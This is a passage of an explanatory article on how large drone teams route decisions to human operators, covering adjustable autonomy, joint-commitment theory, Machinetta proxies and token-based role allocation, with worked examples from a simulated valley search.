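# Robot-Initiated Help Requests and Decision Routing to Operators in Large UAV Teams

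## Why large drone teams must ask for help

An uncrewed aerial vehicle (UAV), or drone, is an aircraft with no pilot on board. Software can fly a drone along a route, and a group of drones can divide up a job such as searching a forest for a missing person. People still make some of the decisions, because they know things the software does not or because somebody has to answer for the result. But one or two people supervising dozens or hundreds of drones cannot watch every one to see when a decision is needed. The software on each drone can instead send a person a message asking for a decision, and follow a prearranged plan if no reply comes. This message is called a robot-initiated help request. Decision routing means getting each request to a person or program that can settle it.

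An operator is a person who supervises several robots or aircraft and answers their requests. The default action is what an aircraft does if no operator answers in time. An agent is the program that makes decisions for one aircraft. Saying that an agent "asks" or "decides" is shorthand for a computation, often a threshold check or a comparison of estimated costs.

### The staffing problem

Taking the pilot out of the cockpit does not by itself reduce the number of people needed. Beal noted in *A Tactical Command Approach to Human Control of Vehicle Swarms* (2012) that flying a vehicle by hand from a distance typically takes at least one person and often more, such as a driver and a mission specialist. According to The Washington Times (2020), the US Air Force's remotely piloted aircraft have crews of two, with an officer who flies and an enlisted member who runs the sensors. Patrolling one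 area day and night generally takes three aircraft in the region and another at home.

By 2012 the Air Force had declared that its "most critical staffing problem is manning its unmanned platforms", a line Time magazine quoted from *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. Eight years later, the Air Force still had too few pilots and sensor crew to meet its own targets and did not track its overall progress in recruiting and keeping them, according to *Unmanned Aerial Systems*, a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress.

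With two-person crews, keeping a hundred aircraft in the air takes two hundred operators at a time, or six hundred over a day of eight-hour shifts, not counting cover for leave. Needing that many people defeats the purpose of cheap drones meant to fly in large numbers. Ukraine's forces are also short of people, and Mukhina reports in *One pilot, five bombers* (2026) that one of their units, Lasar's Group, now assigns a single pilot to a raid by five bomber drones.

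Automation does most of the flying but leaves the judgements to operators. They may have to decide whether a warm patch under the trees is a person or a deer, or whether an aircraft with a third of its battery left should finish its own sector or investigate something another aircraft has detected.

The number of such questions depends on the kind of group. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), a blog post by Artem Veselov, distinguishes a salvo, in which a hundred drones fly pre-programmed routes, from a swarm, in which the drones exchange information, redistribute targets after losses and change their behaviour as a group. A salvo leaves little to decide once it is in the air, but a team that re-plans in flight keeps facing choices that nobody settled beforehand, and these can arise on any aircraft at any moment.

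### Who notices first

In operator-initiated attention, the person monitors the team and decides when to intervene. This can work well for small groups. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes a system for carrying cargo to the front in which the operator marks an area on a map and the software calculates routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS. The operator switches between them with one click and flies them manually only in the final minutes of the mission. One battalion doubled its deliveries within a month. Drones in such a system have little need to request help, because the operator knows in advance when each will need it, and the staggered take-offs presumably spread those moments out.

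A search has no such timetable. Suppose one operator oversees a hundred search aircraft and looks at each in turn for ten seconds. A full round takes nearly seventeen minutes, so a problem that starts at a random moment waits more than eight minutes, on average, before the operator looks at it. Ten seconds may also be too short to notice the problem, because an aircraft circling a ravine looks the same on a map whether or not it is making progress.

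In Beal's design, a human "officer" splits the swarm into units and gives each unit an order, such as to spread out or move to a new position, instead of directing vehicles one by one. Each vehicle sees to its own safety, fuel and servicing before it follows the order, so a neglected vehicle may be idle but should not be in danger. Beal demonstrated such manoeuvres on a simulated swarm of a hundred vehicles. To avoid overloading the operator with data, he proposed showing readings as a continuous map, summarising a unit with a statistic such as its mean remaining fuel, or letting the operator move a viewpoint around and see through the nearest vehicle's camera.

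This solves much of the problem of giving orders to a hundred vehicles, but it is weaker on exceptions that call for judgement. An average hides the one aircraft that is stuck, and a movable viewpoint helps only an operator who already knows where to look.

With robot-initiated requests, the software on each aircraft continuously checks that aircraft's progress and alerts the operator only when there is a problem. The operator's workload then depends on the number of problems instead of the number of aircraft. This increases the number of robots one person can keep working effectively, which researchers call fan-out, but that number is still limited because larger fleets have more problems.

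A drone can request help only if its software detects the problem. If a camera has iced over and the program classifies the grey frames as empty ground, no request will go out. That is a good reason to let operators step in uninvited as well. *Coordinated Multi-Agent Teams and Sliding Autonomy for Large-Scale Assembly*, on robots that build structures together, describes remote operators who can join or leave the team at will without disrupting its coordination.

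### Adjustable autonomy

The general name for this arrangement is adjustable autonomy. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) defines it as entities varying their own autonomy as they operate, by transferring control over decisions to others, typically people, in key situations. The machine makes most decisions itself and hands one over when a person's judgement is likely to be worth the trouble of getting it.

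Their formal statement of the problem has six parts, which are easier to follow with an invented case. Two operators are in charge of a hundred drones searching a mountain valley for missing hikers. Aircraft 41 is searching a wooded ravine, and the search is going badly. The agent is the program on Aircraft 41. The joint activity is the search of the whole valley, and the agent's role is to search the ravine. The decision is whether to give the ravine up. The entities that could make that decision are either operator, the agent itself, and perhaps the agent on a neighbouring aircraft. The coordination constraints are the ties between this role and everyone else's. Here, a ground party is waiting for the ravine search to finish before it sets out. The agent has to choose the actions that give the team as a whole the best expected result.

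The ground party makes this case harder than one person working with one robot. Scerri and colleagues describe earlier methods as committing the agent either to hand over the decision and wait or to act alone. If Aircraft 41 waits while the operator's radio is down, the ground party waits too, but if it acts alone to keep to the schedule, it may fly away from the hikers. They proposed a transfer-of-control strategy instead, a planned sequence in which a decision can pass from one decision-maker to another more than once and the agent can warn the rest of the team of a delay.

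### The path of a request

A request passes through five steps, each of which can fail in its own ways. The agent detects a problem, decides whether to ask, chooses whom to ask, waits, and then either receives an answer or takes the default action.

The plan allowed Aircraft 41 twelve minutes for the ravine, but it has spent thirty because thick tree cover gives the camera few clear views of the ground. The agent cannot directly measure whether continuing is futile, so it compares the time spent with the time planned and raises an alarm when the ratio crosses a threshold that a designer chose. If the threshold is too low, every aircraft over woodland raises an alarm, but if it is too high, Aircraft 41 circles until its battery runs down. Some problems do not show up on any single aircraft. For example, two aircraft may be covering the same ground while each is on schedule. *Adjustable Autonomy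 in the Context of Coordination* (Scerri, Sycara and Tambe, 2004) gives this scattering of the team's members as one of the main reasons why coordination is harder to supervise than a single agent.

Then the agent must decide whether the problem is worth a person's time. The 2002 article lists four rules from earlier research. An agent can hand over a decision when the expected benefit of doing so exceeds that of deciding alone, when its uncertainty is high, when a mistake could cause significant harm, or when it lacks the ability to decide. For Aircraft 41, the rules point to different choices. The agent is uncertain and a mistake could leave a living hiker behind, so two of the rules favour asking. But the agent is able to pick an option, so the ability rule gives no reason to ask. The expected-benefit rule could favour either choice, depending on how long the operators take to reply and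 how much the interruption disrupts their work.

Drones that ask for help too often overwhelm their operators. If each of the hundred aircraft sends one request every twenty minutes, five requests arrive per minute. If each answer takes thirty seconds, that creates two and a half minutes of work every minute, more than two people can do. The harm from asking too seldom is harder to notice, because nobody learns of the decisions that a person would have made better.

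The system must also choose which operator to ask. Suppose one operator has studied the ravine and knows that the hikers left their car at its mouth, while the other is free. Software can detect who is free much more easily than it can estimate who knows more. If it asks both, each operator may leave the request to the other, or the two may give opposite answers.

While the agent waits, it doesn't know when an answer will come or how good it will be. It may not even know whether the operator has seen the request; Scerri and colleagues give the example of an email that the recipient may or may not have read. If Aircraft 41 gets no reply, its message may never have arrived or may be sitting unread in a queue, an operator may still be studying the video, or the reply may have been lost. Each case calls for a different response, and the agent has to choose one without knowing which case it is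 in, while its battery drains, daylight fades and the ground party waits.

The last step is an answer or the default action. Suppose the default, after three minutes without a reply, is for Aircraft 41 to leave the ravine, mark it as unsearched and offer it to another aircraft. This is reasonable if the operators are merely busy, but the answer "stay" may arrive in the fourth minute, when Aircraft 41 is on its way out and another aircraft has accepted the ravine. Unless the software has a rule for late answers, both aircraft may end up there. Waiting indefinitely avoids this conflict but can run the battery flat. A prompt answer may also be wrong if the operator only glanced at one blurred image. When the operators are overloaded, the team often takes the default action, so whoever writes the defaults is making many of the decisions in advance.

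### From office assistants to aircraft

This line of research began with software assistants for office workers. In March 2000, Scerri, Tambe and colleagues examined how to adjust the autonomy of such assistants in *Don't Cancel My Barcelona Trip*. Their group at the University of Southern California ran a system called Electric Elves, which gave each user an assistant named Friday. Friday rescheduled meetings, ordered meals and helped to find speakers for research presentations. It could contact its user through a handheld device, in some cases with GPS attached, but it was often uncertain where the user was or what the user intended, and constant questions would have been a nuisance. The group used the system for more than six months, and it made many thousands of decisions about when to act and when to ask. A user who might be late for a meeting posed much the same problem as Aircraft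 41, with the other attendees in place of the ground party.

From 2003, researchers applied the approach to simulated teams of wide area search munitions, expendable aircraft that search for a target and destroy themselves in striking it. In a 2004 paper, Scerri and colleagues reported initial results with many UAVs and few people. In their design, a small program carries an open decision around the team and either obtains a person's input or makes the decision itself. Machinetta, the team-coordination software most closely tied to this work, dates from the same years. From about 2005, researchers working on robots for urban search and rescue studied similar questions, mostly in simulation.

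Real drone teams in late 2026 are still much smaller than simulated ones. Militarnyi reports coordinated combat groups of three, eight or even twenty-five aircraft, rather than hundreds. In January, the US Defense Innovation Unit (2026), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, opened a $100 million prize challenge for software to task and coordinate whole fleets. The Pentagon will publish the results only when the challenge is complete, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026).

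## Team proxies built on shared commitments

If Aircraft 41 stops searching its ravine, the ground party and the neighbouring aircraft need to know, or they will keep planning as if the search were still under way. The software that came to carry requests between drones and operators handles such cases with one general rule, rather than a separate rule written for each. The rule comes from a theory of what people commit to when they act together.

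### What a joint commitment requires

Joint intentions theory explains the difference between ordinary traffic and a convoy, which Cohen and Levesque (1991) compared in *Teamwork*. Drivers in traffic coordinate by obeying signs and signals, but nobody would call that teamwork. Drivers in a convoy behave more like a single agent with its own goal.

*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) shows that a group does not necessarily act together just because each member intends to do its part and everyone knows this. Its example is one driver leading another home. Two aircraft can have the same problem. Suppose Aircraft 41 is searching a ravine, where rock walls block its radio, and Aircraft 42 is circling above the rim to relay its video to the operators. Each will do its part as long as the other does, and each has a record of the other's commitment to do so.

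Suppose Aircraft 41 finishes filming the ravine. The arrangement doesn't require it to report this, so it flies to another sector while Aircraft 42 keeps circling over the ravine until its battery runs low. Or suppose the relay radio on Aircraft 42 fails, which makes the joint task impossible. Aircraft 42 goes home, and Aircraft 41 keeps filming even though no one receives the footage.

The arrangement can break down even if neither aircraft has finished or failed. For example, Aircraft 41 climbs briefly to clear a power line. The program on Aircraft 42 has to allow for silent departures, so it treats the climb as one. Aircraft 42 leaves, and Aircraft 41 descends again with no link. A designer who foresaw this might forbid Aircraft 41 to climb, but there is no natural limit to the number of such precautions.

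The theory's remedy is a stricter definition of commitment. In a program, a belief is a stored statement that the rules treat as true, and a goal is a state of affairs that the rules work to bring about. A belief is mutual if every member holds it, every member believes that every member holds it, and so on without end. Call the goal *p* and the reason for pursuing it *q*. Here *p* is a complete search of the ravine, and *q* is that the hikers are still missing. In 1997 Tambe, in *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, set out the definition in a form suited to software. A team has a joint commitment to *p* when three conditions hold:

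1. All members mutually believe that *p* is currently false.
2. All members mutually know that they want *p* to become true eventually.
3. Until they mutually believe that *p* is achieved, unachievable or irrelevant, they mutually believe that each of them holds *p* as a "weak goal".

A member with a weak goal either is still pursuing *p* or has privately discovered that *p* is achieved, unachievable or irrelevant and is now committed to making the whole team believe so.

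The weak goal repairs a flaw in a simpler definition, which treated the team as one large agent that keeps its goal until it mutually believes the goal is finished or hopeless. If Aircraft 42 alone discovers that its relay has failed, it has to drop the goal, which ends the team's mutual goal before the team has formed the required mutual belief. Levesque and colleagues note that a single agent can stop once it finds its goal impossible, but a team may not know what one of its members has discovered. Letting everyone stop as soon as mutual belief wavers would not help, because any doubt about a teammate would then end the commitment.

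Under the full definition, the discovery ends the joint commitment, but Aircraft 42 still has to report the discovery. In return, Aircraft 41 must keep going until it receives a message, even if its program estimates that Aircraft 42 has probably left. This rule can waste effort, but Levesque and colleagues defended it by arguing that each member can count on its partner to tell it when the work is futile, whereas a team whose members quit at the first doubt would break up. Under the rule, Aircraft 42 stays in place during the climb over the power line because it has received no message that the search is over.

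The theory assumes that members can always reach mutual belief, which real radio links do not allow. The sender needs an acknowledgement because a report may get lost, but the acknowledgement may get lost too, so no finite exchange of messages can guarantee mutual belief. Levesque and colleagues note in a footnote that the reason *q* can include an expiry date, so that the members agree in advance when the commitment will lapse. Working systems use similar workarounds, such as acknowledged messages and time limits.

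### From STEAM to TEAMCORE

Tambe turned to the theory after his simulated helicopter pilots failed to coordinate in demonstrations in 1995 and 1996. In one run, a company commander broke off an engagement and flew home, leaving the rest of the company at the battle position. In another, the company halted while a scout flew ahead. The scout crashed into a hillside, and the others waited indefinitely for its report. One pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle but did not tell the others, who planned a long detour around it. The programmers at first added a special coordination plan for each failure, but they could do so only after it had occurred, and new failures kept appearing as the missions grew more complex.

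STEAM, short for "a Shell for TEAMwork", replaced those patches with about 300 general rules. Before the team starts a joint step, one member sends a request and the others confirm or refuse. The step begins only if all confirm, and a member whose message has not got through must send it again. Smaller groups commit to their own parts of the plan in the same way. STEAM also weighs the drawbacks of sending a message against the risk of poor coordination without it, since radio traffic can be expensive or dangerous. Tambe used the rules for attack helicopters, for transport missions with up to sixteen pilots and for simulated soccer.

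The duty to report would have stopped the commander from leaving silently, but it would not have helped when the scout crashed, because a crashed aircraft cannot send a message. STEAM therefore has the other members track whether a teammate can still perform its role. If the teammate cannot, the team forms a new joint intention to replan, and another member can take over the role.

STEAM's rules were part of each pilot program, so a team could include only agents whose code the programmers could change. *Toward Team-Oriented Programming* (Pynadath, Tambe and colleagues, 1999) described TEAMCORE, which moved the rules into a separate program, or wrapper, attached to each agent. The wrapper handled only teamwork and could not sense or act in the outside world. The programmer described the team's structure, its goals, the conditions for starting and ending each goal, and any ordering between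 tasks, and the wrappers worked out which messages to send. In a simulated evacuation, the programmer specified that transport helicopters could not pick up civilians until their escorts were in position and observing. TEAMCORE connected at least eleven agents, written in four programming languages, for this mission. Eight were helicopter pilots, and the others planned routes, gathered information about threats and took orders from a human commander.

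Separating teamwork from flying split the relevant information between two programs. A pilot agent might observe that a helicopter had crashed but have no record of which helicopters were on its team, while its wrapper had the team plan but could not see the crash. Pynadath and colleagues therefore had the wrapper work out which observations could end the current plan and ask the pilot agent to watch for them.

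### Inside a Machinetta proxy

By 2003 the wrappers had become proxies for people and robots as well as for software. Scerri, Johnson and colleagues (2003), in *Getting Robots, Agents and People to Cooperate*, tested them in an earthquake response in which software agents drove simulated fire trucks, a person acted as fire chief, and a real robot and a paramedic searched a building. The paramedic's proxy ran on a handheld computer. Earlier proxies had given each role to the first volunteer, which was often a poor match. Later ones had used auctions, which generated too much traffic for a large team with many plans.

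Machinetta is the successor to the TEAMCORE proxies. Wang, Lewis and Scerri describe it in *Cooperating Robots for Search and Rescue* as free software written in Java, with five modules. One module coordinates with other proxies, one stores the proxy's beliefs, and one decides which choices to refer to the team member. These three stay the same across applications. Programmers tailor the other two, one of which exchanges messages with other proxies and the other with the proxy's own aircraft or person. The modules interact only through the stored beliefs, so a programmer can replace one without rewriting the others.

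In the valley search, a hundred aircraft and two operators would need 102 proxies. Each proxy holds the same library of plan templates. A template lists the conditions that start a plan, the roles in it and the constraints between those roles, such as which role must come first. It does not specify who will fill the roles or what messages they will exchange.

Suppose the camera on Aircraft 41 picks up a warm patch under the trees. The interface module turns the detection into a belief, "possible person at this location". That belief meets the starting condition of a template for investigating sightings, so the proxy creates a plan with three roles: one aircraft takes a second look from another angle, one relays the video, and somebody judges whether the patch is a person.

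The proxy then has to find members for those roles without consulting everyone. It uses small programs that move between proxies, each containing one piece of the coordination work. *Coordinating very large groups of wide area search munitions* (Scerri, Liao and colleagues, 2004) calls these programs coordination agents. One agent carries the new plan, so that other proxies can recognise it and avoid starting a duplicate. Others each carry a single role until they reach a member able and free to take it. Further agents carry information, such as the location of the warm patch.

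When the second-look role reaches Aircraft 57, its proxy can accept the role without asking anyone, then pass a list of waypoints to the autopilot. For other roles, the proxy may leave the choice to its team member. Wang and colleagues give the example of entering a burning building to rescue somebody, a role that the person who would go in should accept or decline.

If the patch turns out to be a deer, the plan ends. The member that discovers this must tell the others on the plan, and their proxies then release their roles. The proxies fulfill the duty to report from joint intentions theory by sending an ordinary message.

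### Operators as team members

Judging whether the patch is a person is also a role, and an operator can fill it. The rest of the team treats an operator's proxy as another member with a list of capabilities, which might include "can identify a person in a video image". The agent carrying the role can therefore reach an operator the same way it would reach an aircraft, without a special procedure for people. The operator's proxy then chooses whether to show the question on a screen or send it to a handheld device. If one operator goes off shift, another with the same capability can receive the role.

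Joint commitment also helps the operator. If a second aircraft gets a clear view of the deer while the question is still waiting on the operator's screen, the operator's proxy receives the update because it is part of the plan, and it can withdraw the question. Without these updates, an operator returning to a screen full of questions might spend the first few minutes answering ones that no longer matter.

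The scheme works less well for people than for aircraft. A proxy can check an aircraft's battery, but it cannot detect whether an operator is looking at the screen or is willing to answer another question. It also has only the information the operator enters. If the hikers' family phones to say they are safe at home, the operator has made the kind of private discovery that joint intentions theory covers, but a hundred aircraft will keep searching until someone enters the news.

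### Relaxing mutual belief in large teams

STEAM's rules call for every team member to learn when a team plan ends, which is manageable with sixteen pilots. If each of 200 members sent one update a minute to all the others, the network would have to deliver 39,800 messages a minute. Members of a larger team also have more to keep track of. *Challenges in Building Very Large Teams* (Scerri, 2004) attributed the small size of earlier proxy teams to their reliance on accurate models of the team and its task.

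*Scaling Teamwork to Very Large Teams* (Scerri, Xu and colleagues, 2004) divided the team into subteams that change as plans start and finish. Members working on a plan keep one another informed about it, and the rest of the team does not need to follow the details. If each of the 200 members belonged to one subteam of twenty, the same rate of updates would produce 3,800 deliveries a minute. The group reported teams at least ten times larger than any previously published, and the 2004 munitions work coordinated 200 simulated aircraft with no central commander.

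Information still has to cross from one subteam to another. Each proxy has a fixed set of associates, which are the other proxies it can message directly. These links join the whole team into a small-world network, in which any two members are only a few links apart even though each is directly linked to only a few others. If every proxy had eight associates, a message could reach up to eight proxies in one step, 56 more in two and 392 more in three. Overlapping lists of associates would reduce those numbers, but a team of 200 would still be only a few steps across.

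Subteams also overlap, because one aircraft can have roles in several plans. Take two subteams of twenty, drawn at random from 200 members. They share nobody only if all twenty members of the second come from the 180 who are not in the first. Writing C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* members from *n*, the chance that they share at least one is:

1 − C(180, 20) / C(200, 20) ≈ 1 − 0.109 ≈ 0.89

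A quicker approximation treats the second subteam's twenty places as independent draws, each with a nine-in-ten chance of missing the first subteam, and gives an overlap probability of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 0.88. Even if the two subteams have no member in common, a third subteam of twenty has a 79% chance of including a member of each. Overlap depends heavily on subteam size, and two subteams of five share a member only about 12% of the time. Real subteams are also not random, because aircraft at the same end of the valley will tend to work together. Subteams at opposite ends will therefore overlap less often than the formula predicts.

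A shared member can carry news between groups or notice that their plans conflict, so information is likely to spread. Under the team-wide joint commitment in the original definition, however, Aircraft 41 could count on hearing from any teammate that learned the hikers were safe. With subteams, it can count only on members working on the same plan. News from elsewhere may arrive late or not at all, so two subteams may investigate the same warm patch. In a search, such duplication wastes some flying time, but with expendable munitions, a second attack on a target already destroyed wastes an aircraft.

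### One person and three robots

Wang and colleagues tested whether Machinetta helped a person control a group of robots. Fourteen paid participants each searched for victims in a simulated damaged building, using three wheeled robots with cameras and laser scanners. They could set waypoints, drive a robot directly or turn its camera, and they marked victims on a shared map. Each participant completed two twenty-minute trials in different layouts, one in automatic mode and one in manual mode, and half started in automatic mode.

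In automatic mode, the robots' proxies identified the places that still needed exploring and exchanged their planned routes so that two robots did not cover the same ground. A robot that the participant had been driving resumed exploring after six seconds without input. In manual mode, the proxies did not cooperate, and a robot stopped after carrying out its last command.

Participants explored more of the building in automatic mode (p = 0.002) and found more victims (p = 0.044). Eleven of the fourteen thought the automation had helped, one saw no difference, and two thought it had made things worse. The result for victims is fragile because it comes from a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the expected direction. The usual two-tailed test would double the p-value to 0.088, above the conventional threshold of 0.05.

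Participants also switched between robots more often in automatic mode (p = 0.027), and those who switched more found more victims. Differences in switching accounted for about 48% of the variation in the number found. Wang and colleagues suggest that frequent switching helps because victims may be visible only briefly as each robot moves past them. Alternatively, people who were good at the task may have both switched more often and found more victims.

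The comparison provides little evidence about teamwork in particular. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, the automatic mode added path planning and independent movement as well as coordination, so three robots exploring without coordination might have outperformed robots that stood still between commands by just as much. The experiment did not test help requests either. Participants decided which robot to attend to, which is feasible with three robots on one screen.

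### Live flights

*Transitioning Multiagent Technology to UAV Applications* (Scerri, Von Gonten and colleagues, 2008) describes how Carnegie Mellon University and the defence company L-3 Communications later took Machinetta out of simulation and used it to fly small aircraft that locate radio transmitters. The aircraft had wingspans of about a metre and a half, and one suggested use was finding lost hikers who carry beacons. Each aircraft's proxy kept a map of where transmitters might be and planned routes through the areas of greatest uncertainty. When the estimates were good enough, the design called for sending an aircraft with a video camera and having a person identify what it found.

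These proxies coordinated much more loosely than a joint commitment would require. Each sent its planned route to some of the others, and the team could tolerate the loss of those messages. If a proxy had no current route for a teammate, it assumed that the teammate had moved at random from its last known position. Some searches overlapped as a result, but unlike Tambe's helicopters, no aircraft was left waiting for a message that never came.

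The flights did reveal a similar problem between the proxies and their aircraft. Machinetta issued updates so quickly that waypoint commands for different aircraft sometimes collided in transmission, and some never arrived. An aircraft that reached its last waypoint circled there until another command came. The same problem occurred in L-3's detailed simulation, which included the radio network, but not in Carnegie Mellon's simpler one. In a very early simulation, a different fault had sent the aircraft out of the operating area. L-3 added software that checked whether each waypoint was inside the area and let people override Machinetta at any time.

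Scerri and colleagues reported in 2008 that nobody had yet commercialized the system. In *Scaling up wide-area-search-munition teams*, Sycara and Scerri (2009) returned to the munitions that had prompted much of the work on large teams. The first such munition flew a preprogrammed search pattern on its own until it found a target or ran out of fuel.

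## Passing tasks as tokens among hundreds of aircraft

In the valley search, proxies passed the role of taking a second look at a warm patch from one to another until it reached Aircraft 57. No central planner chose that aircraft, and most of the team received no information about the role. How a team fills its roles also affects the operators, because unfilled roles are one source of requests to them.

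A central planner would need an up-to-date score for every aircraft in every open role. With a hundred aircraft and forty roles, that is 4,000 scores, and they change as the aircraft move and drain their batteries. *Token Approach for Role Allocation in Extreme Teams* (Scerri, Farinelli and colleagues, 2004) proposed a method that avoids collecting them, called LA-DCOP (low-communication approximate distributed constraint optimization). Each role is represented by a token, a message passed between aircraft. Only the aircraft holding the token may take the role, so two aircraft cannot both take it, and neither has to check with the rest of the team.

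### The acceptance rule

Each aircraft has a capability score between 0 and 1 for each kind of role. For a second look, the score might combine camera quality with flying time to the spot. The token carries a threshold. An aircraft that receives the token keeps it if its score exceeds the threshold and it has the resources to do the job, such as enough battery. Otherwise it passes the token on. If an aircraft ends up with more roles than it can perform, it keeps the combination with the highest total score and passes on the rest.

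Suppose Aircraft 41 sends out the second-look token with a threshold of 0.6, and the token visits the others in the order shown.

| Aircraft | Capability | Resources | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.35 | Free | Passes the token on |
| 23 | 0.75 | Already has a role scoring 0.9 and can do only one | Passes the token on |
| 57 | 0.70 | Free | Keeps the token |
| 88 | 0.90 | Free | Never receives the token |

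The team filled the role with three messages. A planner that collected a report from each of the four aircraft and then sent one order would have needed five messages, but it would have picked Aircraft 88, which is better suited. In a team of a hundred, the planner would need 101 messages, while the token might still need only a few. With a threshold of 0.8, the token would have passed Aircraft 57 and reached Aircraft 88 one message later. With a threshold of 0.95, it would have kept circulating.

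### Setting the threshold

LA-DCOP sets the threshold that should give the team the best expected performance. It works from estimates of how capability is spread across the team, because nobody knows each member's score. A simplified case shows the trade-off. Suppose *n* aircraft each have time for one role, there are *m* roles of the same kind, and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With a threshold *T*, about *n*(1 − *T*) aircraft qualify, and their average capability is (1 + *T*)/2. If the value of a filled role equals the capability of whoever fills it, the team's total is:

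V(*T*) = min(*m*, *n*(1 − *T*)) × (1 + *T*)/2

As long as enough aircraft qualify for all the roles, raising the threshold improves the total because better aircraft fill them. Once too few qualify, raising it further leaves more roles empty, and the total falls. When there are fewer roles than aircraft, the best threshold is therefore 1 − *m*/*n*.

For a hundred aircraft and 20 roles, that gives a threshold of 0.8 and a total of 18. With 80 roles, the best threshold drops to 0.2 and the total rises to 48. A team that kept its threshold at 0.8 with 80 roles would still score only 18, leaving 60 roles unfilled and 80 aircraft idle. Using a threshold of 0.2 with 20 roles would be a smaller mistake, reducing the total from 18 to 12.

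The formula leaves out the time a token spends travelling. At the threshold it gives as best for 20 roles, the last token would have to reach the only qualified aircraft still free out of a hundred. A real team would probably do better with a somewhat lower threshold.

### Roles that must start together

If Aircraft 57 accepts the camera role but no other aircraft accepts the role of relaying the video, its second look at the warm patch is useless. When several plans run at once, Aircraft 57 could be waiting for a relay partner while the best relay aircraft waits for a camera partner in a different plan.

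LA-DCOP handles such groups with potential tokens. One aircraft takes charge of the group and sends out several potential tokens for each role. An aircraft that keeps one offers to perform the role if the team can fill the others, and continues its current work in the meantime. Once every role has at least one offer, the aircraft in charge confirms one aircraft for each role and releases the rest. No aircraft flies to the warm patch until the whole group is ready. This requires extra messages and delays departure.

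### Results with thousands of agents

In *Allocating Tasks in Extreme Teams* (2005), Scerri, Farinelli and colleagues gave 2,000 tasks to teams of 500 to 5,000 simulated agents. They compared LA-DCOP with a centralized greedy program, which assigns tasks to the best agents available, and with the distributed stochastic algorithm (DSA). In DSA, each agent sends its choice to the agents it might conflict with, then changes that choice with some probability if doing so would improve the result.

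LA-DCOP earned slightly less reward than the greedy program but sent about one ten-thousandth as many messages, and about one millionth as many as DSA. DSA suits problems in which each agent conflicts with only a few others. When a team assigns roles, any two agents capable of the same role can conflict, so under DSA nearly every agent in a team of thousands has to keep sending updates to nearly every other agent.

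The group also ran LA-DCOP inside 200 Machinetta proxies, where thresholds gave no benefit in the UAV domain. A plausible reason is that the aircraft were too alike. A threshold helps when a better candidate is worth searching for, but if almost any nearby aircraft can do the job, it only makes the token travel further.

### Learning where to send a token

A token passed at random will visit many aircraft that have no use for it. In *An Integrated Token-Based Algorithm for Scalable Coordination* (2005), Xu, Scerri and colleagues used tokens to represent roles, information and resources such as blocks of airspace. Each aircraft could pass a token only to its few direct neighbours in a small-world network, and it chose among them using the tokens it had already seen.

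For each token, a proxy stores the probability that each neighbour is the best one to send it to. If a neighbour earlier passed on information about the ravine, aircraft in that direction are probably working there, so a role in the ravine should go the same way. If a neighbour passed on a similar role, the aircraft behind it have already turned that role down, so the new one should go elsewhere. The proxy multiplies each probability by a number called relevance, which is above 1 for encouraging evidence and below 1 for discouraging evidence, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Xu and colleagues give an example with five neighbours:

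| Neighbour | Probability before | Evidence | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | None | 0.12 |
| B | 0.40 | Sent a token with relevance 1.2 | 0.56 |
| C | 0.20 | Sent a token with relevance 0.4 | 0.09 |
| D | 0.20 | None | 0.23 |
| E | 0.10 | Has just sent this token | Almost 0 |

The token goes to B. This rule needs little computation and replaces an exact calculation, which would be far too slow because it would have to weigh every possible state of the whole team.

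Xu and colleagues also let thresholds change. A role token's threshold drops each time an aircraft refuses it, so a token that starts out too demanding becomes easier to place. The token stops after a set number of hops. A resource token's threshold rises while an aircraft holds it, so an aircraft holding a block of airspace has to give it up unless its need is great.

A simulation tested the scheme on 400 UAVs with an average of four neighbours each. The team had to carry out 50 plans, each with four roles, and an aircraft could take a role only if it was close to the right region and held one of the three tokens for the airspace there. Steering with all three kinds of token earned almost double the reward of random passing and needed fewer messages to reach any given reward. Steering with only one kind helped less.

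In a further test with teams of 200 to 800, the number of messages per agent stayed roughly constant, whether agents steered the tokens or passed them at random. Steering lowered the number so much that teams of 800 with steering sent fewer messages per agent than teams of 200 without it. The test counted the messages needed to reach a fixed reward under otherwise identical conditions, so a team of 800 sent about four times as many messages in total as a team of 200 to get the same amount done. No single aircraft had more traffic to handle, but a radio channel shared by the whole team would have had to carry more.

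### Tokens against auctions

Xu's (2007) doctoral thesis, *Token-Based Approach for Scalable Team Coordination*, compared tokens with a method designed to find the best allocation, which neither of those tests did. In that method, a central auctioneer collected bids from 100 simulated agents and chose the winners to maximize the team's reward. When there were many tasks, tokens earned more than half as much reward as the auction with a tenth of the messages.

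When tasks required rarer skills, the auction's reward fell because fewer agents could bid, while the reward from tokens barely changed. Xu also tried a hybrid that used tokens to announce auctions only to the agents likely to bid well. In short missions, plain tokens almost matched the hybrid, because an agent can take a token immediately but has to wait for an auction to close.

All of these agents ran in an abstract simulator. They sent messages as objects within one program, exchanged resources without penalty, and travelled at the same speed. Physical robots have handled distributed allocation on a similar scale, though not with tokens of this kind. In *Distributed Multirobot Exploration, Mapping, and Task Allocation*, Vincent, Fox and Ko (2008) describe algorithms that they verified on teams of up to 100 robots searching areas with no existing communications network.

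### What one score leaves out

LA-DCOP gives an aircraft one capability score per role and treats that score as independent of its other roles. This assumption fails when roles require travel, because one role can bring an aircraft closer to another. Aircraft 57, twenty kilometres from a warm patch, would normally have to fly the whole way for a role there, but if it has already accepted a role one kilometre from the patch, the second role adds very little flying.

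Okamoto, Brooks and colleagues (2011), in *Allocating Spatially Distributed Tasks in Large, Dynamic Robot Teams*, replaced the single threshold with rules that take the whole route into account. They ran 200 simulated robots with 2,000 tasks and compared four ways of deciding whether to accept another one:

- The plain version of LA-DCOP adds the task to the end of the route if the total length stays below a limit.
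- The marginal-cost rule inserts the task where it adds the least distance and accepts it if that addition is small enough.
- The myopic rule replans the route greedily for each new task and caps the number of tasks a robot may hold.
- The fourth rule accepts a task only if it raises the number of tasks per unit of distance.

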